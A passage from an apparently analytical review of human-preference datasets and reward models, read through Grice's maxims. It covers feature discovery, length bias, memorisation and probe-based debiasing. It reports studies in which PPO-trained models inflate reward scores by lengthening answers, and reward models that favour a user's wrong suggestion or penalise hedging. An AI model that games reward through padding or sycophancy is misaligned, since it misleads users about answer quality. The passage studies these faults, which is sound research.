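$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

where *z*<sub>*j*</sub> is the feature's value, ℓ<sub>Δ</sub> is the difference in word count, and σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Raising the feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that people choose A by *e* to the power β<sub>*j*</sub>. Movva and colleagues also report a plainer figure, the change in A's predicted chance of winning when A rather than B has more of the feature. They shuffled the order of the responses, so a change of +36 points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 68% of the time at equal length.

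### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues predicted choices from the features alone with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance. A reward model fine-tuned on the same data reached 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of its improvement over chance. That share was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the features miss most of what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF.

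As a second check, the features can be compared with annotators' own explanations of their preferences, which the autoencoder never used. For 5,000 comparisons from Community Alignment, GPT-5 judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. But GPT-5 was told to ignore direction, so the feature "does not discuss AI" would match the explanation of an annotator who liked the discussion of AI. The result shows that the features capture things annotators mention, but not that the regression correctly identifies whether annotators like or dislike them.

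The descriptions match their features only loosely. Their fidelity averaged 0.33, and a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass the test with 300 pairs and 32 features. On Reddit, one feature described as a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote raised the win rate by 29 points, while another described as a detailed response of several sentences with explanations lowered it by 10 points. The two features must differ in a way the descriptions miss. Movva and colleagues advise treating descriptions as a starting point and reading the underlying pairs.

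### The findings sorted by maxim

Preferences for direct, on-topic answers and for structured formatting recurred across the datasets. Most others were specific to one dataset. The table sorts some of the features under the maxims they most resemble.

| Nearest maxim | What the response does | Dataset | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | Gives practical suggestions instead of an ethical or philosophical critique | Community Alignment | +36 |
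| Relation | Answers with substantive content that fits the context | Tulu 3 | +41 |
| Relation | Gives focused advice instead of brief enthusiasm | HH-RLHF | +6 |
| Quantity | Gives a short, minimal reply | Tulu 3 | −34 |
| Quantity | Gives a brief reply without explanation | PKU-SafeRLHF | −28 |
| Manner | Uses coherent, fluent language | Tulu 3 | +43 |
| Manner | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | Community Alignment | −48 |
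| Manner | Uses headings, lists and bold type | LMArena | +19 |
| Manner | Keeps a neutral tone without swearing | HH-RLHF | +14 |
| Manner | Uses slang or informal language | Reddit | +7 |

The large effect for relation in Community Alignment looks like the best evidence for a maxim, but the losing responses did discuss the user's subject. They turned practical questions into moral or political ones. Grice would probably still object, since such replies don't serve the purpose of the exchange.

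The harder problem is that the autoencoder never receives the prompt. GPT-5 had the prompt when it wrote the description "directly answers", but the value of the feature it was describing depends only on the two responses. That value can reflect whether a text resembles practical advice, but not whether the advice answers the question in the prompt. Every feature in the table is therefore a surface proxy in the strict sense, including those with descriptions that sound like maxims.

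Formatting had the largest effect in Community Alignment, where the response in paragraphs won only about 26% of the time. Some people prefer lists for their clarity. One annotator, for example, chose a cycling itinerary because its list format made the route easier to understand. But this preference varied more between annotators than any other, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs, so preferring lists is partly a matter of taste. The feature closest to clarity itself is coherent, fluent language, which was found in Tulu 3.

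Preferences about tone can reverse from one dataset to another. Movva and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label the same set of features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. These results are compatible under Grice's principle, by which the right tone depends on the purpose of the exchange. Reddit's votes come largely from onlookers, who may want to be entertained, while HH-RLHF's annotators were asking for help. A reward model trained on a mixture of the two would have to infer from the prompt which kind of exchange it was scoring.

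Safety preferences also conflict between datasets. LMArena voters disliked refusals (−31 points), often choosing toxic content instead, whereas HH-RLHF annotators disliked responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests (−14 points). HH-RLHF annotators also disliked admissions of uncertainty (−14 points), which the transparency maxim sometimes requires.

### Correlation and cause

Movva and colleagues caution that they can't be sure any feature causes people's choices. Each effect comes from a regression on one feature and length, so it can include the influence of anything else that accompanies the feature. If practical answers in Community Alignment usually came as lists, part of the 36 points would be due to the list format. When a joint regression included the ten strongest features in each of five datasets, 47 of the 50 remained significant, so most don't simply duplicate one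 another. The joint regression still can't rule out causes that aren't among those features. For example, annotators may reject responses about environmental sustainability because the topic was irrelevant to the question, rather than because they disliked it.

To show that a feature affects people's choices, researchers would have to edit it into or out of a response, change nothing else, and ask people to choose again. Movva and colleagues instead ran an experiment on reward models. They took LMArena pairs in which one response strongly showed the refusal feature and reversed the labels. Reversing 1,000 labels raised the safety test score of a reward model trained on the data from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance was 25%. Its other abilities held steady. Changing a pattern in the labels can therefore change what a reward model learns, whatever people's reasons for choosing were. Reversing labels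 on the "directly answers" feature would be a similar test for something close to relevance.

### What a dataset is able to teach

Movva and colleagues first identify a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the features on which the two responses in a pair differ. They then identify its expressed preferences, which are the features that predict which response people chose. Measurable preferences depend on how the developers produced the responses. Finding them requires no labels, so developers can check them before paying annotators.

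Annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start a conversation guided by their values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models, with settings that made the output more random, and the responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment prompted a single model for four responses with diverse values, and these differed more in content. The strong preference for direct answers may be partly due to this method, because a model told to express different values will sometimes bring them into answers where they aren't relevant.

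A dataset cannot teach a norm on which its pairs never differ. Suppose a reward model's score is *aR* + *bS*, where *R* is relevance and *S* is everything else. The difference between two scores is then

$$a(R_1 - R_2) + b(S_1 - S_2)$$

If both responses are always equally relevant, the first term is zero and *a* disappears from the loss. Any value of *a*, including zero or a negative number, then fits the data equally well. The reward model may still favour relevance, because it starts as a language model trained on a lot of sensible conversation, but it will not have learned to do so from the comparisons. As with coherence in HelpSteer2, this situation is probably common, since capable models nearly always answer the question they are asked.

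A norm may be missing from the 32 features even though the dataset can measure it. The autoencoder is more likely to find differences that are large and frequent, and a larger autoencoder finds more differences. Movva and colleagues obtained 24 distinct, describable features from Community Alignment with a 32-feature autoencoder and 72 with a 128-feature one.

### Why the prompt added so little

If people choose the response that best fits the prompt, knowing the prompt should make their choices easier to predict. Movva and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on the full embeddings, and including the prompt made almost no difference to how well the classifiers predicted choices. The table gives the AUC for five datasets.

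| Dataset | Embeddings of the responses only | Embeddings with the prompt | Fine-tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.770 | 0.762 | 0.833 |

Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. A linear classifier that receives the prompt's vector *p* as extra inputs computes *w*·*e*<sub>Δ</sub> + *v*·*p*. The second term is the same whichever response comes first, and the order is random, so it can't help predict which response was preferred. Embedding the prompt and response together as one text avoids this problem, but helps only if the resulting vector encodes how well the response fits the prompt. Movva and colleagues mention both arrangements.

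A better test adds interaction terms, which let the weight on each aspect of a response change with the prompt. Adding them raised the average AUC only from 0.717 to 0.726, but the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

Movva and colleagues suggest that responses often reveal what the prompt asked. An answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" gives the destination and the budget, so a reader could judge its relevance without seeing the prompt. If so, the result is compatible with people caring a great deal about relevance.

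Another possibility is that choices depend little on how well a response fits the context. People may care more about format, tone and refusals, or they may care about relevance but rarely see two responses that differ in it.

Or the embeddings may be too coarse. A single vector for a whole response may encode its subject and style but omit that the response gives a library's closing time to someone who asked for the opening time. The classifier then can't use that information, even though it is in the text and the choices depend on it.

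The datasets probably differ in which explanation applies. On LMArena, the reward model used the full text but scored only 0.004 higher than the classifier, which used only response embeddings. The embeddings therefore lose little information that this reward model could use. On HH-RLHF the gap is 0.142, and the gain from interaction terms suggests that some of it comes from the prompt. But the reward model also uses more detail from the responses than the classifier does, so the gap doesn't measure the value of context alone.

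Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, obtained much larger gains when they predicted the choices of three LLM judges instead of people. They used 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM. Features from response differences alone gave AUCs of 0.61 to 0.67. A neural network that also received the prompt's embedding, and the products and differences of the prompt and response embeddings, reached 0.81 to 0.84. This shows that embeddings can hold more information than a linear classifier extracts. Wedgwood and colleagues credit the network's nonlinearity, but unlike the simpler methods, it also used the prompt and learned from the judges' choices. They don't say whether they scored the network's features on pairs used to train it, which would inflate its AUCs.

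Three experiments would help to separate the explanations. The first is to train the same reward model with and without prompts. If it does equally well without them, coarse embeddings are not the reason. The second is to delete phrases in the responses that restate the question, then test the model without prompts again. If accuracy falls, those phrases had been supplying information about the prompt. The third is to give people the context test. If their choices reverse when the question changes, people care about how well a response fits the question, regardless of what the classifiers can detect.

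Whichever explanation is right, a classifier that sees only the responses is almost as accurate as a reward model on LMArena, even though it can do no better than chance on the context test. A model can therefore be highly accurate on ordinary preference pairs without having learned anything about relevance.

### Principal components of a reward model

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older method of finding the directions along which data vary most. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, used it to turn one reward model into many. The last layer of a typical reward model computes the score as *w*·φ(*x*, *y*), where φ is the model's internal vector for the prompt and response, and *w* is a single learned direction. For about 550,000 pairs, Luo and colleagues calculated

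$$z = \phi(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - \phi(x, y_{\text{rejected}})$$

and found the principal components of these differences. Each component can replace *w*, so a model with vectors of 2,048 numbers yields 2,048 different scores. Luo and colleagues call the result Decomposed Reward Models. Unlike the features from the sparse autoencoder, these scores can depend on how a response relates to its prompt.

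The components contain little information about which responses people chose. They come from the matrix Σ, the average of *zz*<sup>T</sup>. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns *z* into −*z*, which leaves *zz*<sup>T</sup> unchanged. Random labels would therefore produce the same components, apart from the effect of centring the data first. The components describe preferences that could be measured, and information about the preferences people expressed comes mainly from the reward model that supplied the vectors.

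Luo and colleagues offer a derivation connecting the components to reward learning, and describe the connection as approximate. They replace 1 − σ(*t*) with ½ + *ct* for small *t*, but don't give the constant *c*, which is −¼. With that value, their final equation holds only if Σ has a negative eigenvalue, which is impossible for a covariance matrix, so the case for the method has to rest on its results.

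Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 components on separate benchmarks. With a small reward model, the best component ranked 96.4% of the humour pairs correctly, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary single score. Choosing the best of 100 components on the test itself makes the method look more accurate than it is. In a fairer comparison, they learned how to weight the 100 components from five examples of each attribute. Average accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 84.8% for the better of two sets of random directions weighted in the same way. Much of the benefit seems to come from having many directions to combine, regardless of what they represent.

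No component is known to match a maxim. The attributes with the finest detail were user-friendliness, storytelling, linguistic creativity, scientific rigour and humour, and Luo and colleagues did not examine the components by hand. PCA would also be a poor tool for isolating maxims, because it forces its components to be uncorrelated, while norms such as quantity and relevance overlap. When Movva and colleagues replaced their autoencoder with PCA, the average number of components with a reliable description fell from 19.6 to 4.9 out of 32. Wedgwood and colleagues found 4 with PCA and 18 with an autoencoder.

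The 18 features in Wedgwood and colleagues' main analysis don't match the maxims either. The differences they highlight concern refusals, concreteness, empathy and personal growth. In a separate analysis of Reddit's academic forum, they report that people preferred concise, informal comments while GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones, which would be relevant to the maxims of quantity and manner. But across the two forums in the study, GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Either their preferences are nearly opposite or a step in the analysis reversed some labels, so this finding needs checking.

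### Letting a language model propose the reasons

Other researchers skip the vectors and ask a language model to write candidate reasons directly. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), the goal is a short list of principles, or constitution, from which a language model can reconstruct people's choices. Formally, the method searches for the constitution *c* with at most *n* principles that maximises

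$$\text{agreement}\big(p_{\text{original}},\ p_M(c)\big)$$

Here *p*<sub>*M*</sub>(*c*) stands for the choices that model *M* makes when it follows *c*, and agreement is the percentage of them that match the original choices. A language model first proposes principles that might explain the original choices. An algorithm then groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. Finally, the model tests which of the remaining principles help recover the original choices.

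The method does produce some principles close to the maxims. When Movva and colleagues ran it, one principle for Community Alignment was that a response "directly answers the user's question with specifics", and one for LMArena mentioned creativity and clarity. A judge needs to see the question to apply the first of these, so it comes closer to relevance than anything the autoencoder could measure. But the method missed that LMArena voters dislike refusals and like Markdown formatting. Across five datasets, 28 of its 50 leading principles significantly predicted choices, compared with 43 of 50 features from the autoencoder. A language model asked to explain a vote may give general words such as "clarity" even when something more specific decided it.

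The maxims appear most plainly in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), in which Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou gave GPT-4o 18,319 single-turn comparisons from Chatbot Arena, told it which response the user had preferred, and asked for the likely stylistic reasons. They merged the 4,469 distinct preferences it produced into broader categories and kept the 21 that each applied to at least 1% of the data. The five most common were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%), conciseness (15%) and relevance (15%). These cover all four of Grice's groups, with thoroughness and conciseness as the two halves of quantity.

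These percentages measure how often GPT-4o gave a reason, not how strongly the reason affected choices. As was the case for Kim and colleagues' labels, GPT-4o knew which response had won and could always find a reason. To check the reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 50 people to choose from a list containing GPT-4o's suggestion, alternatives and "other reasons". The people picked GPT-4o's suggestion more than 70% of the time, but they had also been told which response won, and some alternatives were easy to rule out. For example, one alternative for a question about what cars and computers have in common was a concise explanation of a sonnet's theme.

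Vodrahalli and colleagues also trained two small language models on the comparisons in each category, and an LLM judge scored how well the models' responses showed that quality. Training on "conciseness" shortened responses by about 60%. Training on "thoroughness", "accuracy" or "relevance" produced no significant change in either model, and training on "clarity" made one model's responses significantly less clear. They suggest the causes were small datasets and a training method better suited to style than to facts. Dataset size can't explain why training worked for conciseness but not relevance, since the two labels had almost equal shares of the data. The models' responses may already have been relevant enough to leave little room for improvement, or the pairs labeled "relevance" may not have differed consistently in relevance.

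*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) discovers dimensions without using people's choices. A language model reads pairs of options, lists reasons why someone might choose each, and condenses them into named dimensions with a low and a high end. The model then compares options on each dimension. A Bradley-Terry model converts those comparisons into scores, and a regression finds the direction in embedding space that best predicts the scores.

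For chatbot responses, the method produced 15 dimensions, including conciseness, clarity, structure and depth. These represent the norms of manner and quantity well, but relevance and truth are missing, probably because the method describes a typical person who would prefer each end of a dimension. Some readers want depth and others want brevity, but hardly anyone wants an irrelevant or false answer, so relevance and truth don't look like dimensions of taste. The 15 dimensions also accounted for only 6% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 15 to 17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines.

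Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method with human participants only on dilemmas and films. Restricting a preference model to the named dimensions improved its predictions by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with using the same number of random directions. They then let some participants confirm or remove the model's verbal descriptions of their tastes. For films, this did not improve predictions, but participants clearly preferred the resulting descriptions. People can thus find an account of their preferences convincing even when it predicts their choices no better. This is a reason to be cautious about using human approval to validate the categories from Chatbot Arena.

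## Do reward models value informativeness or length?

Under the maxim of quantity, a speaker should give enough information and no more. Length is a natural proxy for the amount of information because a writer can rarely add information without adding words. A longer response is often better if the shorter one lacks something the user needs, but once a response contains everything the user needs, extra words only take up reading time. A rule that longer is better therefore rewards giving enough information, but it also rewards giving too much. In the library example, the long answer would win under this rule both for a visitor who wants general advice and for one who only wants the closing time.

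Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest why reward models pick up this rule. People find complex answers hard to evaluate, so they may treat length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model then has to compress everything people value into one number. It keeps the link between length and quality because a single score can represent that link more easily than conciseness, which depends on the question. This hypothesis fits the known findings, but Wang and colleagues don't test it experimentally.

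### Length in early preference training

The best-known early evidence comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT, with human choices between long answers to questions; Stack, with upvotes on technical answers; and RLCD, with conversations and labels that a language model produced. They then used PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a 7-billion-parameter language model against each reward model. PPO raises the reward model's score for the language model's responses, while a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point.

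Responses grew longer in all three settings. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared scores before and after training within each bin. They also replaced the learned reward with one that looked only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

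This reward is highest when the response is exactly *L* tokens long, where *L* is a fixed target for each dataset. Language models acting as simulated annotators then compared the trained models' responses with those of the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
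| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. When a stronger penalty kept the lengths closer together, the figure rose to 15%. Stack depended less on length partly because its responses were already near the maximum length before training.

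Despite these win rates, another comparison on WebGPT suggests that the simulated annotators didn't simply like long answers. The longest of eight responses from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time, while the model trained on length alone won 56% of the time with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out repetitive padding, so the model could reach the target length only by writing more descriptive answers. If so, rewarding length also made the answers more informative.

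In the worst case, the learned reward model captured little besides length. On WebGPT, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and it predicted 61.5% of choices. Singhal and colleagues then rebalanced the training pairs so that the longer response won no more often than the shorter one. The correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On RLCD, the same rebalancing left the correlation almost unchanged (0.67 before and 0.62 after), so the bias can't come only from longer responses winning more often in the training data. These models were small by today's standards, and developers have since worked to remove the bias.

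### When a longer answer really is better

A preference for longer answers is only a fault if the extra length adds nothing that people want. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two cases. They assumed that the quality of a response *z* to an instruction *x* is the sum of two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

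*D* is desirability, which doesn't depend on length and covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. *H* is information mass, the amount of information in the response, measured with conditional entropy. Longer responses usually have more of it.

They tested the split by prompting GPT-4 to answer the same instructions in different ways and then to judge the answers. Answers repeated three times in a row were three times as long but contained no new information, and they won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details had about the same measured information mass as the originals, and they also lost heavily. The judge therefore didn't reward length alone.

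People also compared some of the answers with either GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 363 words, or reference answers from the same length band, each band spanning 200 words.

| What GPT-4 was told to write | Wins against ordinary answers, GPT-4 judging | Wins against ordinary answers, people judging | Wins against answers of similar length, people judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concise answer | 16.0% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
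| A detailed answer | 65.8% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| A detailed, relevant and logical answer | 70.2% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

People rejected the concise answers even more often than GPT-4 did, so a reward model that ranks them low correctly predicts human choices. This partly justifies reward models that score longer answers higher. The concise answers also lost most comparisons with answers of similar length. Either the instruction to be brief removed things people wanted, or the reference answers were still somewhat longer within the 200-word band.

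The defence is only partial because information mass uses entropy to measure how much a response contains, while Grice was concerned with how much the user needs. The library's locker rules would add to the information mass of an answer whether the user asked only about closing time or was planning a visit. In a case Hu and colleagues describe, GPT-4 wrote well over 500 words when asked whether a tweet was offensive. The GPT-4 judge preferred this answer to a shorter one, but people chose the shorter one because such a simple question didn't warrant so much text. An average over 805 varied instructions hides cases like this when most of the instructions call for some detail.

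Hu and colleagues also gave the concise, ordinary and detailed answers to ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise answers the lowest, which Hu and colleagues call length bias. But by their own account of quality, the detailed answers also contained more information, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models reward length or information. For nine of the ten models, the score rose more from concise to ordinary answers than from ordinary to detailed ones. The maxim of quantity would predict such diminishing returns as answers approach the right amount of information. It also predicts that scores will fall once an answer exceeds that amount, but averages over many instructions can't show whether they do.

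Their last experiment suggests that length explains less of the benefit of preference training than it did in the 2023 work. They compared the open Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO lengthened the largest model's average response from 184 to 267 words and raised its win rate against ordinary GPT-4 answers by 8.3 percentage points. Against answers of similar length, the gain was still 7.0 points. The smallest model gained 4.7 and 3.2 points respectively.

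### What reward models memorise

When a reward model correctly predicts that people preferred the shorter of two responses, it may have learned a general rule about when shorter is better, or it may treat longer as better and have memorised the exceptions. Only the general rule would show that it has learned both halves of the maxim of quantity, which are to say enough and to say no more than is needed. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) introduces a way to distinguish the two explanations.

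They used PRISM, with 57,900 preference pairs, and the English part of Community Alignment, with 137,000. For each dataset they trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets. Every pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was missing from the other five, and all the pairs from one user stayed together, so that a model couldn't learn a person's tastes from their other conversations. For each pair they then calculated its counterfactual memorisation (CM):

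$$\text{CM} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training data}\big]}_{\text{training memorisation}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]}_{\text{test generalisation}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the reward model assigns to the person's actual choice, averaged over the relevant training runs. If *p* is 0.90 when the model has trained on a pair and 0.35 when it hasn't, the pair's CM is 0.55, and the model gets the pair right only because it has trained on it. A CM near zero could come from 0.95 and 0.93, for a pair that follows a rule the model has learned, or from 0.20 and 0.18, for a pair the model gets wrong even after training on it. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore also analysed the two terms separately.

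To find out which pairs behave in which way, they labelled every response with 84 features, using standard language-processing tools, specialised classifiers and GPT-4.1-nano.

| Group | Number of features | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 28 | Emotions and sentiment in the response |
| Dialogue acts | 23 | What the opening sentence does in the conversation |
| Rule-based labels | 16 | Behaviours such as complying, refusing or adding a disclaimer |
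| Length and complexity | 9 | Number of words and sentences, sentence length, variety of vocabulary |
| Politeness | 4 | Degrees of politeness |
| Sycophancy | 3 | Support for the user's view, such as accepting their framing without question |
| Anthropomorphism | 1 | How far the response presents its author as animate |

Verhoeven and colleagues added information from the datasets, such as which language model wrote each response, who the user was and how strongly the user preferred the winner. A small neural network then predicted each term of the formula from the differences between the two responses. They measured its success on held-out pairs with R², the share of the variation it predicted.

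| Quantity predicted | R² on PRISM | R² on Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Training memorisation | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Test generalisation | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Counterfactual memorisation | 0.39 | 0.33 |

These values are high for such a simple description of a conversation, but they are not due to surface features alone. The strength of people's preferences by itself predicted training memorisation with an R² of 0.36 on PRISM and 0.47 on Community Alignment.

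The reward models overgeneralised simple rules, which is the most important finding for quantity. On unseen pairs, they tended to favour whichever response was longer, more complex and more compliant with the request, so they did well when people had chosen that response and badly when they hadn't. After training on the exceptions, the models got many of them right, as they would if they had learned a rule and memorised the exceptions to it. On PRISM, length and complexity had more than twice as much influence on predictions for unseen pairs as for seen ones (0.36 against 0.15 on the study's measure of importance). For unseen pairs, they also had nearly three times as much influence as the dialogue acts.

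Verhoeven and colleagues found similar evidence with a sparse autoencoder. They based it on the design of Movva and colleagues and added a step that linked its features to regions of high and low memorisation. On PRISM, when models predicted a pair well both before and after training on it, the preferred response tended to be long, neutral and fully compliant. The pairs that models had to memorise tended to have brief preferred responses, some of them a single word. Models also had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal.

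A reward model's memorised exceptions do not help when a developer trains a language model against its score, because the language model writes new responses that are not in any preference dataset. The reward model scores these by its general rule. It could therefore agree with people about short answers throughout its training data and still push an assistant towards long ones.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models memorised the wrong pairs. Training improved predictions most on pairs where people had a strong preference, whereas ideally a model would learn those obvious choices as general rules and save memorisation for close calls. The Bradley-Terry loss may encourage models to memorise strong preferences because it keeps falling as the gap between two scores grows, so a model can lower its loss by widening the gap on pairs it already ranks correctly. On PRISM, Verhoeven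 and colleagues also built preference strength into the loss, which could directly produce part of the effect, but the effect also appeared on Community Alignment without that addition.

The reward models also memorised traces of how the datasets were made. On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model wrote each response. Users preferred some of those language models, and the reward models seem to have learned to recognise their styles. On Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Those users didn't differ from the others in their English or their topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

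Verhoeven and colleagues found that length and complexity alone explained almost none of the variation in how well a model did on unseen pairs (R² was 0.00 on PRISM and 0.01 on Community Alignment). A simple rule that longer is better should have produced a higher R², so length may matter mainly in combination with other features. The study also doesn't show whether the exceptions contain a rule that the models missed. If some people simply like short answers, a model can't predict their choices from the text alone and can only get them right by memorising them. Keeping all of a user's pairs together makes this problem more likely, because a model tested on that user hasn't trained on any of their choices.

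The reward models were also small, with 1 billion parameters. Verhoeven and colleagues trained them for three passes over the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after one. They chose the longer training to make memorisation visible, so they probably found more of it than there would be in normal use. They repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, which memorised slightly more. Its results correlated strongly with those of the smaller model, and the same groups of features mattered most. Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

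### Reward models that penalise length

A cleaner test of length holds an answer's correctness fixed and changes only how long it is. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another*, using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution by the same language model, averaging 171 and 184 words. They then had the model lengthen the correct solution, to 477 words on average, without changing the answer. A reward model that tracks correctness should score the correct solution above the incorrect one about equally often, whether the correct one is short or long.

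They tested five reward models. One was from 2023 and based on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four were recent, and one, Skywork-Llama-8B, led a public ranking of reward models at the time. The table gives the share of problems where each model preferred the correct solution, before and after a correction that Fein and colleagues developed.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before | Verbose correct solution, before | Concise correct solution, after | Verbose correct solution, after |
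|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but it picked the correct one 84% of the time when that solution was longer. It was rewarding length, and its apparent skill disappeared with the correction. The four recent models had the opposite bias. They were all less likely to prefer a correct solution when it was made verbose, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate of preferring it fell by 25 percentage points. The developers had curated the training data to stop these models from favouring long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that the curation overcorrected.

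Grice would also rate the verbose solution below the concise one, since a school maths problem rarely needs 477 words. But he considered verbosity a lesser fault than falsehood, and these models sometimes ranked a correct but verbose solution below a wrong one.

### Removing a bias from inside the model

The correction works on the reward model's internal state just before it produces a score. Fein and colleagues collected these states, which are vectors, for verbose and concise correct solutions. They subtracted the average concise vector from the average verbose one and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction **p** that stands for verbosity, which they call a probe. For any new response with internal state **h**, they removed the part that lies along the probe:

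$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

With α = 1, the setting they used for length, this removes the component completely. The same formula can fix biases in opposite directions. If the last layer computes the score as **w**ᵀ**h**, the correction changes it by

$$-\alpha(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{p})$$

When the reward model favours verbosity, **w**ᵀ**p** is positive, so verbose responses lose points relative to concise ones. When it penalises verbosity, **w**ᵀ**p** is negative and they gain points.

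Without retraining, the correction narrowed the gap between concise and verbose solutions to the maths problems in every model. The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues also used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt, which is closer to how developers use them. On maths, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On general instructions, using a probe built from similar prompts, the average correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Even before correction, length had only a weak effect on how these models ranked answers to the same prompt.

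The correction based on the probe from maths problems worked less consistently on the varied responses in RewardBench 2. It cut the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. AllenAI-Llama-8B had penalised verbose maths solutions, so the correction raised its scores for longer responses relative to shorter ones on all prompts, including those where it already scored longer responses higher. These correlations mix responses to different prompts, so they may partly reflect the prompts themselves, but they suggest that length did not affect scores in one consistent way that the correction could remove.

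### Other biases in the same reward models

Fein and colleagues used the same five models to look for faults beyond length. Several concern other norms of conversation.

A good reward model should rank direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. When they hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. When both answers were wrong and only one was hedged, the models usually preferred the direct one. Removing an uncertainty probe cut the drop in accuracy to less than two points in every model. The corrected models still preferred direct answers on questions they could judge correctly, and usually preferred hedged answers on the rest. The correction therefore removed a general bias against hedging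 but left some ability to distinguish when hedging is appropriate.

Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model judged correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time. A probe for agreement with the user often reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but it also reduced agreement with correct ones, which suggests that the models represent the two in much the same way.

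When a question listed several options, the models' accuracy depended on where the correct option appeared in the list. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the recent models tended to favour the first. Removing position probes helped some models but not all.

**Style of particular language models.** Scores also correlated with how closely a response matched the distinctive style of a particular language model. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. This fits Verhoeven and colleagues' finding that reward models trained on PRISM learned to recognise which model wrote a response.

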